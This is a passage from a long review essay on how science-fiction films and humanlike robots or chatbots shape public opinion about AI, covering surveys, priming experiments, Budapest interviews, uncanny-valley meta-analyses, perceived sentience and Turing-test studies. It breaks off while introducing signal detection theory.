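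News pictures and product launches also influence how people picture AI. When they borrow from films, as XPeng's launch did, fiction still has an influence, but a survey that measures only how many films people watch would miss it.

Fiction might change what people think slowly or quickly, or it might mainly give them something to say. The communication researcher George Gerbner proposed a slow effect he called cultivation, in which years of repeated viewing move people's idea of the real world towards the world on the screen. If he was right, people who watch a lot of science fiction should think differently about AI from otherwise similar people who watch little, and a single film should make hardly any difference.

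Fiction can influence opinions about AI quickly, through priming. A reminder of *The Terminator* makes killer robots easier to think of for a while, so they have more influence on the person's next judgments. This should work on anyone who knows the film, and it should wear off. Researchers can test for priming by reminding half of a sample about such films before asking for an opinion and reminding the other half afterwards.

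Stories can also give people examples to use in conversation. The sociologist William Gamson studied how people talk about public issues and found that they draw on the media, friends and their own lives as needed. A person describing a world ruled by machines might say "like *The Matrix*" because it saves time. If people use films this way, they would mention them often, including ones they find silly, without the films necessarily changing their opinions.

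### People who watch a lot of science fiction

In June 2010, the computer scientist Laurel Riek brought a robot that copied people's faces to a London screening of *Blade Runner*, where the audience wore costumes. For *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011) surveyed 132 visitors before they entered the room with the robot, and later another 155 people online. Everyone marked which of 12 robot films they had seen and filled in a standard questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots.

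People who had seen more of the films tended to feel warmer towards robots. The correlation between the number of films seen and negative attitudes was −0.28, so the number of films accounted for about 8% of the variation. Seeing *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* or *WALL-E*, which all have likeable robots, was associated with slightly warmer attitudes. None of the films with menacing robots was associated with colder attitudes.

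The result is the opposite of what we would expect if killer-robot films simply frightened people, but it doesn't show that films make people like robots. People who buy tickets to dress up for *Blade Runner* probably already liked technology, and Riek and colleagues acknowledge that science fiction fans may find a future with robots easier to imagine.

The same problem affects a figure that the University of Delaware publicised from the first wave of Brewer's survey. Among Americans who often watched science fiction, 67% wanted more development of AI, compared with 55% of those who didn't watch it. When Brewer and colleagues later allowed for education, income, gender, trust in scientific authority and other differences, the link with science fiction was no longer statistically significant, so those differences explain at least part of the gap.

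The Delaware team surveyed 1,205 of the same people again in the autumn of 2020. This is a better design because it can show whether viewing comes before a change in opinion. Watching science fiction in March did not predict any change in support for AI by the autumn, while following technology news predicted a small rise. Science fiction fans who followed technology news became more favourable, and fans who talked a lot about technology became less so. But adding these combinations explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation, and their effects ran in opposite directions, so it would be unwise to rely much on them.

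Brewer's data also allow a rough check on whether watching science fiction makes people picture a robot when they think of AI. Frequent viewers were more likely to name a fictional AI, with the odds rising by about a third for each step on a four-step scale of viewing. (The paper prints an odds ratio of 10.02, but its own coefficient gives 1.32, so this looks like a misprint.) But frequent viewers were no more likely than others to give an answer in the general science and technology category, where most answers were "robots". That category also included "computers" and "algorithms", so the check is imprecise, but it doesn't support the claim that watching more science fiction makes people picture a robot.

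Nader and colleagues asked people where they got their information about AI. Those who named entertainment were just as likely as everyone else to believe AI could take over the world. They were more likely than others to think it could replace human jobs, but so were people who named the news.

The team then compared people who thought that entertainment portrayed AI realistically with people who didn't, and here they reported strong links to attitudes about AI. Of those who found the portrayals realistic, 42% said they could have an emotional relationship with an AI, against 15% of the others. The first group was less worried about jobs and surveillance. The team also reported that this group was 1.3 times more likely to believe in an AI takeover (p = 0.005), a gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

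The paper's data don't support that last result. The counts are 108 of the 455 people who found the portrayals realistic (24%) and 33 of the 175 who didn't (19%). A chi-square test gives a p-value of about 0.19, so a gap of this size could easily be chance. This result also matters more than the others because it is the only one that connects fiction with fear of a takeover. Even a solid link wouldn't show that fiction causes the fear, since people who already expect machines to take over have good reason to call a film about it realistic.

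All of these surveys compare people who watch more with people who watch less. This comparison can reveal fiction's influence only if light viewers have been less exposed to its ideas. If everyone has already seen killer robots in jokes, adverts and news pictures, heavy and light viewers will give similar answers even though the idea originally came from fiction. The surveys are therefore evidence against a simple form of cultivation, in which each extra film adds a little more fear, but they can't rule out an influence that has reached the whole population.

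### What happened when researchers controlled the exposure

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, writing for Good Authority, described an experiment in which they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Some people read about "autonomous weapons" and others about "killer robots", the name that campaigners for a ban prefer. They were also asked which films they had seen from a list of hit films and franchises, several about killer robots. Half the sample got the film questions before giving their opinion, as a reminder, and the other half got them afterwards.

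Neither the label nor the reminder made a significant difference. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had found that people disliked the weapons whether or not the question used the words "killer robots", and that support for a campaign to ban them was the same either way. When asked for their reasons in their own words, few mentioned science fiction.

The experiment found no significant difference, but it could have missed a small effect. With about 500 people in each half, the difference between the halves on a yes-or-no question has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. Reading a list of film titles is also a much weaker reminder than watching a film. Still, the result is evidence against a large effect from merely mentioning killer robots, which critics of the campaigners often allege.

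People who had seen a lot of science fiction were the exception. They opposed autonomous weapons more than others did, and more strongly still if they got the film questions first. The difference between fans and others is a correlation, and fans may also differ in other ways that explain it. The effect of question order is better evidence, because the researchers decided who got the film questions first. It suggests that priming does work on people who have seen many of these films, although results for one subgroup are more likely to be flukes than results for a whole sample.

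Fans were warmer towards robots in London and more hostile to robot weapons in the United States. These findings are consistent, because someone can be fond of WALL-E and still not want a machine deciding whom to shoot. Asking people whether they like robots in general is therefore not a good substitute for asking about a particular use.

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 German students to watch one of two full-length films. One was *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief befriends the humanoid robot that looks after him. The other was *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film of similar length and quality about a man building a time machine. The students answered questions straight afterwards and again about two weeks later.

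Those who had watched *Robot and Frank* said they had a much clearer idea of what a humanoid care robot was. The gap was one point on a five-point scale, and it had hardly shrunk after two weeks. This is the best evidence that fiction can give people a mental model of a robot, and that the model lasts longer than priming would predict. The finding is modest, though, because one of the questions was whether they could name chores that such a robot might do, and the film had just shown them examples.

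The film had no detectable overall effect on students' willingness to use a care robot. The difference was 0.16 points straight after the film and 0.12 points later, both well within the range of chance. Appel and colleagues nevertheless argue that the film worked indirectly. Students with a clearer idea of the robot tended to feel that it fitted in with their own lives and principles, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. The film did give students a clearer idea of the robot, but the later steps are correlations among their own answers. Students who already liked the idea of a care robot may have given favourable answers throughout. With so few students, the experiment could also have missed an overall effect of as much as half a point.

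Brewer and colleagues describe another experiment, an earlier one of their own, that paired pictures of fictional machines with short arguments about AI. Support for AI was highest among people who saw friendly helper robots with an argument about social progress, and lowest among those who saw menacing machines such as Skynet with a warning that the technology could get out of control. The pictures seemed to matter most when they matched the words, so they may reinforce an argument but do little to persuade by themselves. But the groups with the highest and lowest support saw different arguments as well as different pictures, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the pictures alone.

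Fiction can teach people what a robot is like, and reminding committed fans of it may shift their views. These experiments have not shown that a film about a humanlike robot makes the general public more afraid of AI, but they did not test this properly, because the only full-length film used was a gentle comedy-drama about a helpful machine.

### Sixty interviews in Budapest

Surveys and experiments like these mostly test whether fiction changes opinions. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) studied whether it limits what people can imagine. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest aged 19 to 23, half before ChatGPT's release (October 2021 to April 2022) and half after it (October 2024 to February 2025). They excluded STEM students and anyone who worked in IT. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

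Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. The interviewers first asked the students what they associated with AI and robotics, then asked them to describe a very bad future and a very good one, 50 to 100 years away, regardless of how likely either was. They asked separately what the students actually expected to happen. This separation was sensible because people can describe a robot war in detail without expecting one.

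Students readily described bad futures, including humans fighting robots in burning cities, machine dictatorships, and people with nothing left to do, as in *WALL-E*. One said the picture in his head was probably from some film whose title he didn't know. About a third of the students gave a title instead of a description and assumed the interviewer would understand. One answered "Like the Matrix!" when asked for a very bad future.

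The good futures students described were mostly short and vague. Healthcare and education would be better, countries would be safer, and robots would do the dishes. The main theme was ease, and many of these futures resembled the present with better household appliances. A few students described detailed ones, often by extending technology they already used. Hardly anyone drew on a film, and the only fictional sources for a good future were *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. Some chose the good one, including one who said it was easier to imagine because he wanted it to happen.

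Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". They think people have plenty of hope but lack ready-made plots for a good future, while fiction supplies many for a bad one. They worry that people who can't describe the future they want will find it hard to argue for it. As a remedy they suggest backcasting, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there. They want more ambitious stories about AI, whereas they read *Expert views about missing AI narratives* as a call for more realistic ones.

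Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without a prompt. Only eight said that it had not influenced them, and seven of those eight had mentioned it anyway. Students who avoided the genre had picked up its plots from jokes, the internet and other people. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." A comparison of heavy and light viewers could therefore miss much of fiction's influence.

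But the students seldom treated films as forecasts. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. Nearly everyone else thought it exaggerated real problems for the sake of the story. They thought the worst outcomes were either unlikely or a century or two away, and expected something closer to the helpful household robot. One student first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but said she didn't think things would turn out that way. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films unfairly negative.

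The students who spoke after ChatGPT's release drew less on films. They had used AI themselves, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. But some found the old film plots more believable now that a machine could hold a conversation.

The interviews are good evidence that people draw examples from fiction, but weaker evidence that fiction caused the imagination gap. The gap may instead exist because trouble is easier to describe than contentment on almost any subject. One student made a similar point, saying that a future in which everyone is happy has less potential for drama. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to ask the same questions about a technology that appears in few frightening films, such as new building materials, and see whether the gap shrinks. The difference between the two groups of students also has several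 possible causes, since they were different people and much else happened between 2022 and 2024.

These interviews also don't show how often people picture robots unprompted, because the interviewers asked about "robots and artificial intelligence" together. Vicsek and Pinter themselves say that 60 students in one European capital can't represent the general public.

### Are people reasoning from films?

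The best-known warning about using fiction to think about AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the risk of losing control of AI. In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people kept asking whether he meant something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He thought this was the wrong place to start, even for someone who knew the stories were made up.

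Part of his case is that an observation is evidence for a claim only when it would be less likely if the claim were false. Smoke is evidence of fire because there is less smoke when nothing is burning. But James Cameron would have made *The Terminator* whether or not real AI was going to be dangerous, because it was a good story. The film's existence therefore shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the danger.

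Stories also have to be specific. A forecaster can give probabilities for several outcomes, but a screenwriter has to choose one and fill in the details. Each added detail makes the film more vivid and the scenario less likely. If a plot depends on five independent events, each with a 50% chance, the chance that all five happen is about 3%.

The rest of Yudkowsky's case is about psychology. He worried that films set the starting point for people's thinking about AI, though he granted that hardly anyone takes a film as proof. People begin with the Terminator, make some allowance for Hollywood, and end up with something similar, without considering futures that no film has shown them. Psychologists call this anchoring. He also cited priming, arguing that if a single word can tilt someone's judgement, a two-hour film might tilt it much further.

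The logical points don't depend on the survey results, which give the psychological ones mixed support. The Budapest students did much of what Yudkowsky described. Many started from a film and toned it down, typically concluding that it contained some truth but was heavily exaggerated. A milder version of a film's plot isn't necessarily more realistic, though, and the AI that eventually causes trouble might not resemble even a milder Terminator.

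The evidence for his idea that films tilt people's judgements is weaker. Young and Carpenter reminded half their sample of films about killer robots and found no overall change in opinion. Psychologists have also become much more doubtful about priming since 2007, because several famous experiments failed to replicate, although anchoring on numbers has replicated well. The students in Budapest who had used ChatGPT could start from their own experience, so the fictional starting point doesn't seem to be permanent.

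Films can also be useful as thought experiments, which is how some of the students treated them. HAL's story is not evidence that a computer would ever kill its crew, but it can prompt people to ask what happens when someone tries to switch off a machine that has a job to finish. The fallacy is to answer that question by describing the rest of the film instead of giving reasons about real systems.

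Resemblance to a film is also a poor reason to dismiss a danger, because *The Terminator* is not evidence either way about whether machines will turn on people. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that real concerns about AI may lose credibility because they resemble science fiction. Fiction arguably also swayed the students who warmed to AI in reaction to gloomy films.

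## How people react to machines that look almost human

People might find humanlike machines disturbing even without the influence of films. If so, a photograph of an android could affect opinions about AI even among people who have never heard of *The Terminator*. Psychologists have several explanations. Figures that look nearly human may be eerie in themselves, an idea the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori called the uncanny valley. Humanlike machines may also threaten people's belief that humans are special, or they may seem to have minds, which people think machines shouldn't have. These explanations can all be true at once, but they imply different reactions to a robot that passes as human.

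### Mori's curve

Mori published the idea in an obscure Japanese journal in 1970 and called it *bukimi no tani*. *An Uncanny Mind* (Kageki, 2012) traces the English term, "uncanny valley", to a 1978 book by Jasia Reichardt.

*The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012; authorised English translation) plots affinity, roughly how much people warm to something, against human likeness. An industrial robot arm scores low on both. Affinity rises as machines gain faces and limbs, with a toy robot halfway up the first peak, and then falls below zero. Mori put a prosthetic hand realistic enough to have veins and fingerprints near the bottom of this dip. The curve then climbs to a second peak, a healthy living person.

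Mori thought that movement would make the hills higher and the valley deeper. He described a robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka that had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face and a smile that turned creepy at half speed. He advised designers to aim for the first hill, because anyone aiming for the second risked ending up in the valley.

Masahiro Mori drew the uncanny valley curve from personal experience, without any data. He guessed that the eerie feeling is an instinct that protects people from nearby dangers such as corpses.

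Mori's example of the prosthetic hand also combines two possible causes of unease, how the hand looks and feels and the discovery that it is a fake. The hand passes as real until someone shakes it, feels that it is cold and limp, and realises that it isn't real. Either cause might explain why it then becomes eerie, but only the discovery would apply to a robot that looked and moved exactly like a person. Mori's curve implies that people would like such a robot as much as they like each other, as long as nobody told them what it was.

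### How large the effect is

To test the uncanny valley curve, researchers need figures that vary in human likeness and a way to score reactions to them. *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) counted ten ways of producing the figures. Some researchers collect pictures of existing robots, animated characters and people. Others blend a robot's face into a human one in small steps, distort the features of a photographed face, or give a human face a synthetic voice. Some questionnaires ask how eerie a figure is and others ask how likeable it is, although a figure can be unlikeable without being eerie.

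Diel and colleagues combined 247 results from 72 studies and estimated the effect at 1.01 standard deviations, which is large. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means that a typical rating of an eerie figure is lower than about 84% of the ratings of the comparison figures. Studies that distorted faces found the biggest effect, at 1.46, which is unsurprising because misplaced features would make anyone's face disturbing. But studies that used existing robots, characters and people still found an effect of 1.20, so distortion can't be the whole explanation.

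Another meta-analysis from the same year, *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (Mara, Appel and Gnambs, 2022), found no valley. It included only studies that showed people real robots, in person or in pictures and videos, and used the same standard questionnaire. Across 49 studies with 3,556 people, liking rose with human likeness and then levelled off about three-quarters of the way along the scale. Human likeness explained only about 5% of the variation in liking. People rated moving robots as more humanlike than still ones but liked them no more or less, contrary to Mori's prediction about movement.

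This is only a weak contradiction, because hardly any of the robots that Mara and colleagues covered looked human enough to fall into the valley. A third of the ratings were of NAO, a small plastic robot, and almost no average scores for human likeness were above 3.5 out of 5. Mara and colleagues say their data can neither confirm nor reject Mori's main claim. They also suggest that people new to robotics may compare real robots with those in science fiction, which would make any real robot seem less human. If they are right, fiction affects the measurements that researchers use to study reactions to robots.

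The best test on real faces is *Uncanny but not confusing*, by Mathur, Reichling and colleagues. *Navigating a Social World with Robot Partners* (Mathur, 2017) had already reported an uncanny valley across 80 robot faces, but few of those faces looked very human. The team therefore collected 182 photographs, 122 of robots and 60 of people, covering the whole range from obviously mechanical to obviously human. They left out faces that showed much emotion, since a smile could make a face seem both more human and more likeable. At six colleges and universities in four countries, 358 people rated how human each face looked. In a separate session, they rated how friendly or creepy it would be to deal with that robot or person in an everyday situation, such as at a museum's information desk.

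Participants' ratings formed a clear valley, but it lay nearer the mechanical end of the scale than the human end, where Mori had drawn it. People moderately disliked even the very mechanical robots at the top of the first hill. The faces they liked least looked like machines with some human features, rather than almost human. The rise out of the valley also depends heavily on photographs of actual people, whom participants naturally preferred, so it provides little evidence of how they would feel about a robot that looked equally human.

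The effect seems to influence what people are willing to do as well as how they rate pictures. *Conceptualization and Validation of a Novel Protocol for Investigating the Uncanny Valley*, a 2018 paper on three studies with a large set of real robots, found a strong valley in people's willingness to interact with them. But these experiments mostly involve robots that people know are robots, so they can't show how people react when they meet an android without realizing it is one, as some café visitors did with Hiroshi Ishiguro's Geminoid.

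### Mismatched features or doubt about what it is

The oldest explanation for the eeriness is that people can't tell whether they are looking at a person or a thing, and the doubt itself is unpleasant. If this is correct, the faces people find hardest to classify should be the ones they like least.

Mathur and colleagues tested whether people dislike almost-human faces because it is hard to tell if they are robots or humans. Participants saw a face and had to click "robot" or "human" as fast as they could while the researchers tracked their mouse movements. Someone who is sure moves almost straight to the button, while someone who is torn drifts towards the wrong one or changes direction, so the researchers measured how far each path strayed and how often it turned. People did seem to have a boundary between robots and humans, but it was in a different place from the uncanny valley, the range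 of almost-human faces that people dislike. A statistical analysis also found no support for the idea that confusion accounted for the dislike.

*Understanding the Uncanny* reached a different conclusion, that both odd features and ambiguity put people off. In its experiment, 72 people saw pictures of 60 robots and humans, some typical of their kind, some with odd features and some hard to classify. The study by Mathur and colleagues deserves more weight on this point because it used three times as many faces and five times as many people, and measured confusion directly. But a robot that is hard to classify may well have odd features too, so the two causes are difficult to separate.

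A better-supported explanation is that people dislike a figure whose parts don't match, such as realistic skin with glassy eyes. *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* supported mismatched features as one cause of the uncanny valley effect. *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design* (2026) cites an experiment in which making a figure's realism less consistent strengthened the effect, while making the figure harder to categorize did not. It also cites an experiment in which a face and voice were mismatched.

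The cause of this unease may not be specific to humans. Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, tested the predictions of nine theories and found support for one about how people perceive the arrangement of parts in a whole. People become very good at this with familiar things, including cats and houses, so small errors stand out.

If mismatch is the main cause, the uncanny valley depends mostly on how well an android is made, and a better-made one would be less disturbing. The effect also has little to do with AI, since a shop dummy can be eerie without any AI, and a chatbot has no face that could look wrong.

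### Robots as a threat to being human

Other researchers start from the idea that people value what makes their own group different and can become hostile when another group gets too similar. This predicts that an android will worry people because it blurs the line between humans and everything else.

The uncanny valley and the idea that people want to remain distinct from machines lead to opposite predictions about a robot that passes as human. On Mori's uncanny valley curve, liking recovers as the copy approaches perfection. If people want to remain distinct, they should like a perfect copy least, provided they know it is a copy, because it removes the last visible difference.

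In 2016, Francesco Ferrari, Maria Paola Paladino and Jolanda Jetten showed people pictures of mechanical robots, humanoids and androids. People expected androids to do the most damage to humans and their identity, followed by humanoids and then mechanical robots. They also thought androids most blurred the distinction between humans and machines, which accounted for much of the concern. The result fits the theory, but it concerns expected damage to humanity, while studies of the uncanny valley measure how pleasant people find a robot. Someone could find an android attractive and still think society would be better off without it.

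Behaviour can have a similar effect to appearance. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Jakub Złotowski and colleagues. In that experiment, describing a robot as autonomous, meaning that it acts independently of human operators, made people feel that it threatened human uniqueness and identity as well as safety and resources. People who read about autonomous robots also had more negative attitudes towards robots as a whole and were more willing to halt robot research.

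Psychologists call threats to jobs, resources and lives realistic, and threats to values or uniqueness symbolic. The distinction matters for arguments about AI risk because a worker who expects a robot to take over a warehouse and a person who dislikes the idea of an artificial human may give the same answer when asked in a survey whether robots are a threat. Only the worker has a concern that a safety rule or a labour law could address. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that their questions about harm combine the two kinds of threat.

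Pauketat and colleagues also cite research suggesting that humans find machines or animals more threatening when they have abilities people consider uniquely human, such as autonomy or wisdom, than when they have abilities humans share with chimpanzees and chickens, such as feeling pain. A robot that makes its own decisions might therefore trouble people more than one that can suffer.

### Machines that seem to feel

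Kurt Gray, Daniel Wegner and a colleague asked people to compare the mental abilities of various beings, and found that the answers fell along two main dimensions. They called these experience, the capacity to feel such things as hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and agency, the capacity to act, which covers self-control, morality and memory. Recognising another person's emotions counted as agency, so a chatbot that notices a user is sad would rate higher on agency without seeming to feel anything. Later researchers have proposed one, three or five dimensions instead, so the division into two isn't settled.

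People tend to think that they have moral obligations to a being that can feel, and that a being that can act is responsible for what it does.

In 2012, Gray and Wegner proposed that machines become uncanny when they seem to feel. People are used to machines that calculate and carry out instructions, but they think only living things feel. Gray and Wegner also expected a human who felt nothing to be as uncanny as a machine that seemed to feel. Their materials, as Diel and colleagues note, included videos of an android, a written description of a supercomputer and a photograph of a man. Because the supercomputer existed only in a description, badly matched features couldn't explain any unease it caused. Yam (2021) describes the same account for humanoid robots, in which a humanlike body is unnerving because it suggests a humanlike mind.

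In 2023, one in five US adults thought that some existing AI systems were sentient, meaning capable of positive and negative experiences, and the median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive in five years. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reported these results from the first three waves of AIMS, a nationally representative survey of 3,500 US adults. Support for giving sentient AI legal rights was 38%, hardly different from 37% in 2021, although belief that AI has a mind and concern for its welfare had both grown overall.

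These figures are more than three years old, and far more people have used chatbots since. The survey also covers AI in general, so it doesn't show that a body or a face makes people think a machine can feel. The growth came in a period when ChatGPT appeared and a Google engineer made headlines by arguing that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, and both chatbots communicated only through text.

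### An expressive robot that makes mistakes

A robot can also suggest a mind through gestures, without looking much like a person. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when such a robot starts making mistakes. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" with half of the men, and spoke the same words but stayed motionless with the others. In both cases, a hidden person operated it from a script.

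Each man chatted with Pepper and then made decisions with it. For example, he might choose the most useful object to have on a desert island, and Pepper would argue for a different one, or he might rank five paintings and hear Pepper's criticisms. Pepper made sense in the first two rounds, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons. The researchers recorded activity at the front of the brain with a sensor worn on the head, measured the hormone oxytocin in saliva, asked about trust, and counted how often each man changed his decision to match Pepper's advice.

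Once Pepper began making mistakes, it lost more than half its influence over the men's decisions, and their trust in it fell sharply whether or not it was expressive. The two versions differed mainly in the men's physical responses. When the expressive Pepper made mistakes, the men had more activity in brain regions used to think about other minds, and those with higher oxytocin levels trusted the robot less. Oxytocin is known as the "love hormone", so the researchers had expected it to fall when the robot let people down. They now think it may make people more alert to a partner who breaks social rules.

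Accounts of the study differ on whether expressiveness made a robot's mistakes more damaging. One of the researchers told Drexel that a charming robot faces "a steeper price" for a slip, and the paper's abstract calls errors by expressive robots disproportionately damaging to trust. But *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from the same team, reports that mistakes reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains processed the mistakes. The more cautious version seems safer. The proposed chain from brain activity to oxytocin to trust to decisions comes from exploratory analyses, with only about 25 men in each group.

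Drexel's summary also says that participants' brains responded as they would to a person breaking a social norm. No participant in that experiment talked to a human partner who made the same mistakes, so this claim is inferred from what the brain regions involved do in other situations. In the main experiment, the robot's mistakes came last, when participants may have been tired, although the researchers report small supporting effects when they varied the order. The clearest result is that people stop listening to a robot that talks nonsense.

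### Humanlike chatbots and financial risk

Unease is only one possible reaction. Designers usually make machines humanlike because they expect people to trust them more, which could itself be dangerous if people lower their guard. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) tested this with 1,256 people, mostly Americans, who asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had either a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer, the name "David" or a code such as "bot#156", and a friendly or machinelike way of writing. Each person saw one of the eight versions at random, then rated how human the chatbot seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its advice.

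Differences between the eight versions of the chatbot explained less than 2% of the variation in how human it seemed. Writing style had the largest effect, the photograph had a small one, and the name had none. None of the three significantly affected trust.

People who felt that the chatbot was more human trusted it more, especially if they said they knew little about finance. People who trusted its competence thought the advice less risky. But trust based on warmth went with slightly higher perceived risk, although according to the paper's abstract, both kinds of trust reduced it. Among people who considered themselves knowledgeable, those who found the chatbot more human rated its advice as riskier overall. All these links are correlations between people's own answers, and the full statistical model explained only about 7% of the variation in perceived risk.

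Reani and colleagues also mention an older experiment by Kim and McGill that put human eyes on gambling machines. The eyes made people who felt powerless see more risk and people who felt powerful see less, so a humanlike design doesn't affect everyone in the same way. The risk of losing money on a chatbot's tip is also different from the risk that AI poses to society. Someone could easily trust "David" with their savings and still want stricter laws on AI.

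### Whether unease carries over to AI policy

The complaint that androids distort debate about AI is right only if people's feelings about one machine shape their opinions of AI as a whole. Pauketat and colleagues tested something close to this in four experiments with 2,702 Americans. Everyone read about Corion, a made-up "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and searches for information. The researchers varied whether Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither.

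The autonomous Corion could turn itself on at any time. When a cool breeze came in, it turned itself on, dropped its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat instead. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content long afterwards. Participants then said how harmful they thought robots and AI in general might be, for example to future generations, and whether they supported bans on several kinds of advanced AI.

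| Experiment | People | Effect on seeing AI as harmful | Effect on support for bans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy raised it | Autonomy: none found |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience raised it | Sentience raised it |
| 3 | 741 | Autonomy raised it; sentience: none found | Autonomy: none found; sentience lowered it |
| 4 | 1,451 | Autonomy raised it; sentience: none found | None found for either |

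Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in every experiment, although the effect shrank from about 0.28 standard deviations in the first to about 0.11 in the last and largest. Sentience had inconsistent effects, and its effect on support for bans reversed. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the news about AI had changed by the third experiment, after ChatGPT came out, or that labelling autonomy and sentience separately had confused people. They removed the labels in the fourth experiment, and the effect on bans disappeared. The simplest explanation may be that the earlier results in both directions were due to chance.

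These results are hard to reconcile with Gray and Wegner's idea that machines disturb people by seeming to feel, at least if disturbing means threatening. They fit better if finding a machine eerie and finding it dangerous are separate reactions. A computer that enjoys a breeze may seem strange but harmless, whereas one that changes its own goals sounds as if it could hurt someone. Sentience also made people more inclined to treat AI fairly, which might offset some of the fear. However, people didn't fully separate sentience from autonomy. Those who read only that Corion was autonomous thought it more capable of feeling, and those who read only that it was sentient thought it more independent.

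Autonomy never had a significant effect on support for bans, even though the experiments slightly raised people's sense that AI is harmful. This is surprising, because in all four experiments people who thought AI harmful were also more likely to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. A researcher who had only this correlation might conclude that frightening people about AI makes them want to ban it.

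But the experiments could easily have missed a small effect on support for bans. If beliefs about harm drive that support, and this explains the whole correlation between the two, the rise of 0.11 standard deviations in perceived harm in the fourth experiment would increase support for bans by only about 0.06, too little to detect reliably even with 1,451 people. The results do make it unlikely that reading about one autonomous assistant greatly changes what people want governments to do. This agrees with Young and Carpenter's finding that reminding people of killer-robot films made no significant difference to their opinions about autonomous weapons.

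In the 2023 AIMS surveys, 63% of Americans supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. Some people may support banning sentient AI out of concern for the machines, which could suffer if they were built.

Złotowski and colleagues did find that a description of autonomous robots made people more willing to halt robotics research. Unlike Corion, their robots had bodies, which may help turn unease into support for a ban. They also asked about research on the kind of machine people had just read about, whereas one of the Corion questions was about banning "AI-enhanced humans", which has little to do with an office assistant. An experiment could show which difference matters by describing the same assistant with and without a humanlike body, then asking separately about bans on robots and on AI software.

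## How well machines pass as people today, in person and on a screen

Most people in the uncanny valley experiments knew they were looking at a robot, but other researchers have tested whether machines can fool people. Machines have passed as human in typed conversation and in still photographs, and short recordings of cloned voices often pass too. In a recent test of spoken conversation, none of the nine systems passed. In person, androids have fooled some people for a few seconds and others for about a minute, but the androids were always sitting down. There is no good evidence that any robot has walked around among people, talked to them at close range and passed.

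### Typed conversation

Two cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran the best-known modern versions of Turing's test. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), members of the public chatted online with a partner who might be a person or a program. With its best set of instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each judge chatted with a single partner for five minutes. GPT-4 passed 54% of the time, real people 67% and ELIZA 22%.

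In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each judge instead talked to a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then chose which one was human. A program that nobody could tell from a person should be chosen half the time. GPT-4.5, instructed to play a humanlike character, was chosen 73% of the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions, was chosen 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from half. GPT-4o, without those instructions, was chosen 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA.

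The 73% is odd because it means the judges could tell the two apart but got them the wrong way round. If they had reversed every answer, they would have been right nearly three times in four. The traits people look for may partly explain this. In the 2023 games, judges mostly based their decisions on writing style (35%) or social and emotional traits (27%). A program with a good script can imitate both, and may match people's idea of a chatty stranger better than a real stranger does.

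The judges in these tests knew they might be talking to a program, and someone who isn't looking for a machine will presumably miss it more often. But fooling a stranger for five minutes is also much easier than fooling a friend over a week of messages. The models tested are now old, and their successors are far more capable. People may also have become better at spotting machines, since judges who knew more about language models, or had played more games, did better in 2023. Still, it is established that machines can pass as people in short typed conversations.

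### Telling skill from suspicion

The share of people a machine fools is hard to interpret by itself. Judges who suspect everybody will catch most of the machines, but they will also accuse a lot of humans. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for this kind of problem, separates how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to raise the alarm. It needs two numbers. The hit rate is the share of machines that judges call machines, and the false-alarm rate is the share of humans that they call machines. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is then:

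d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

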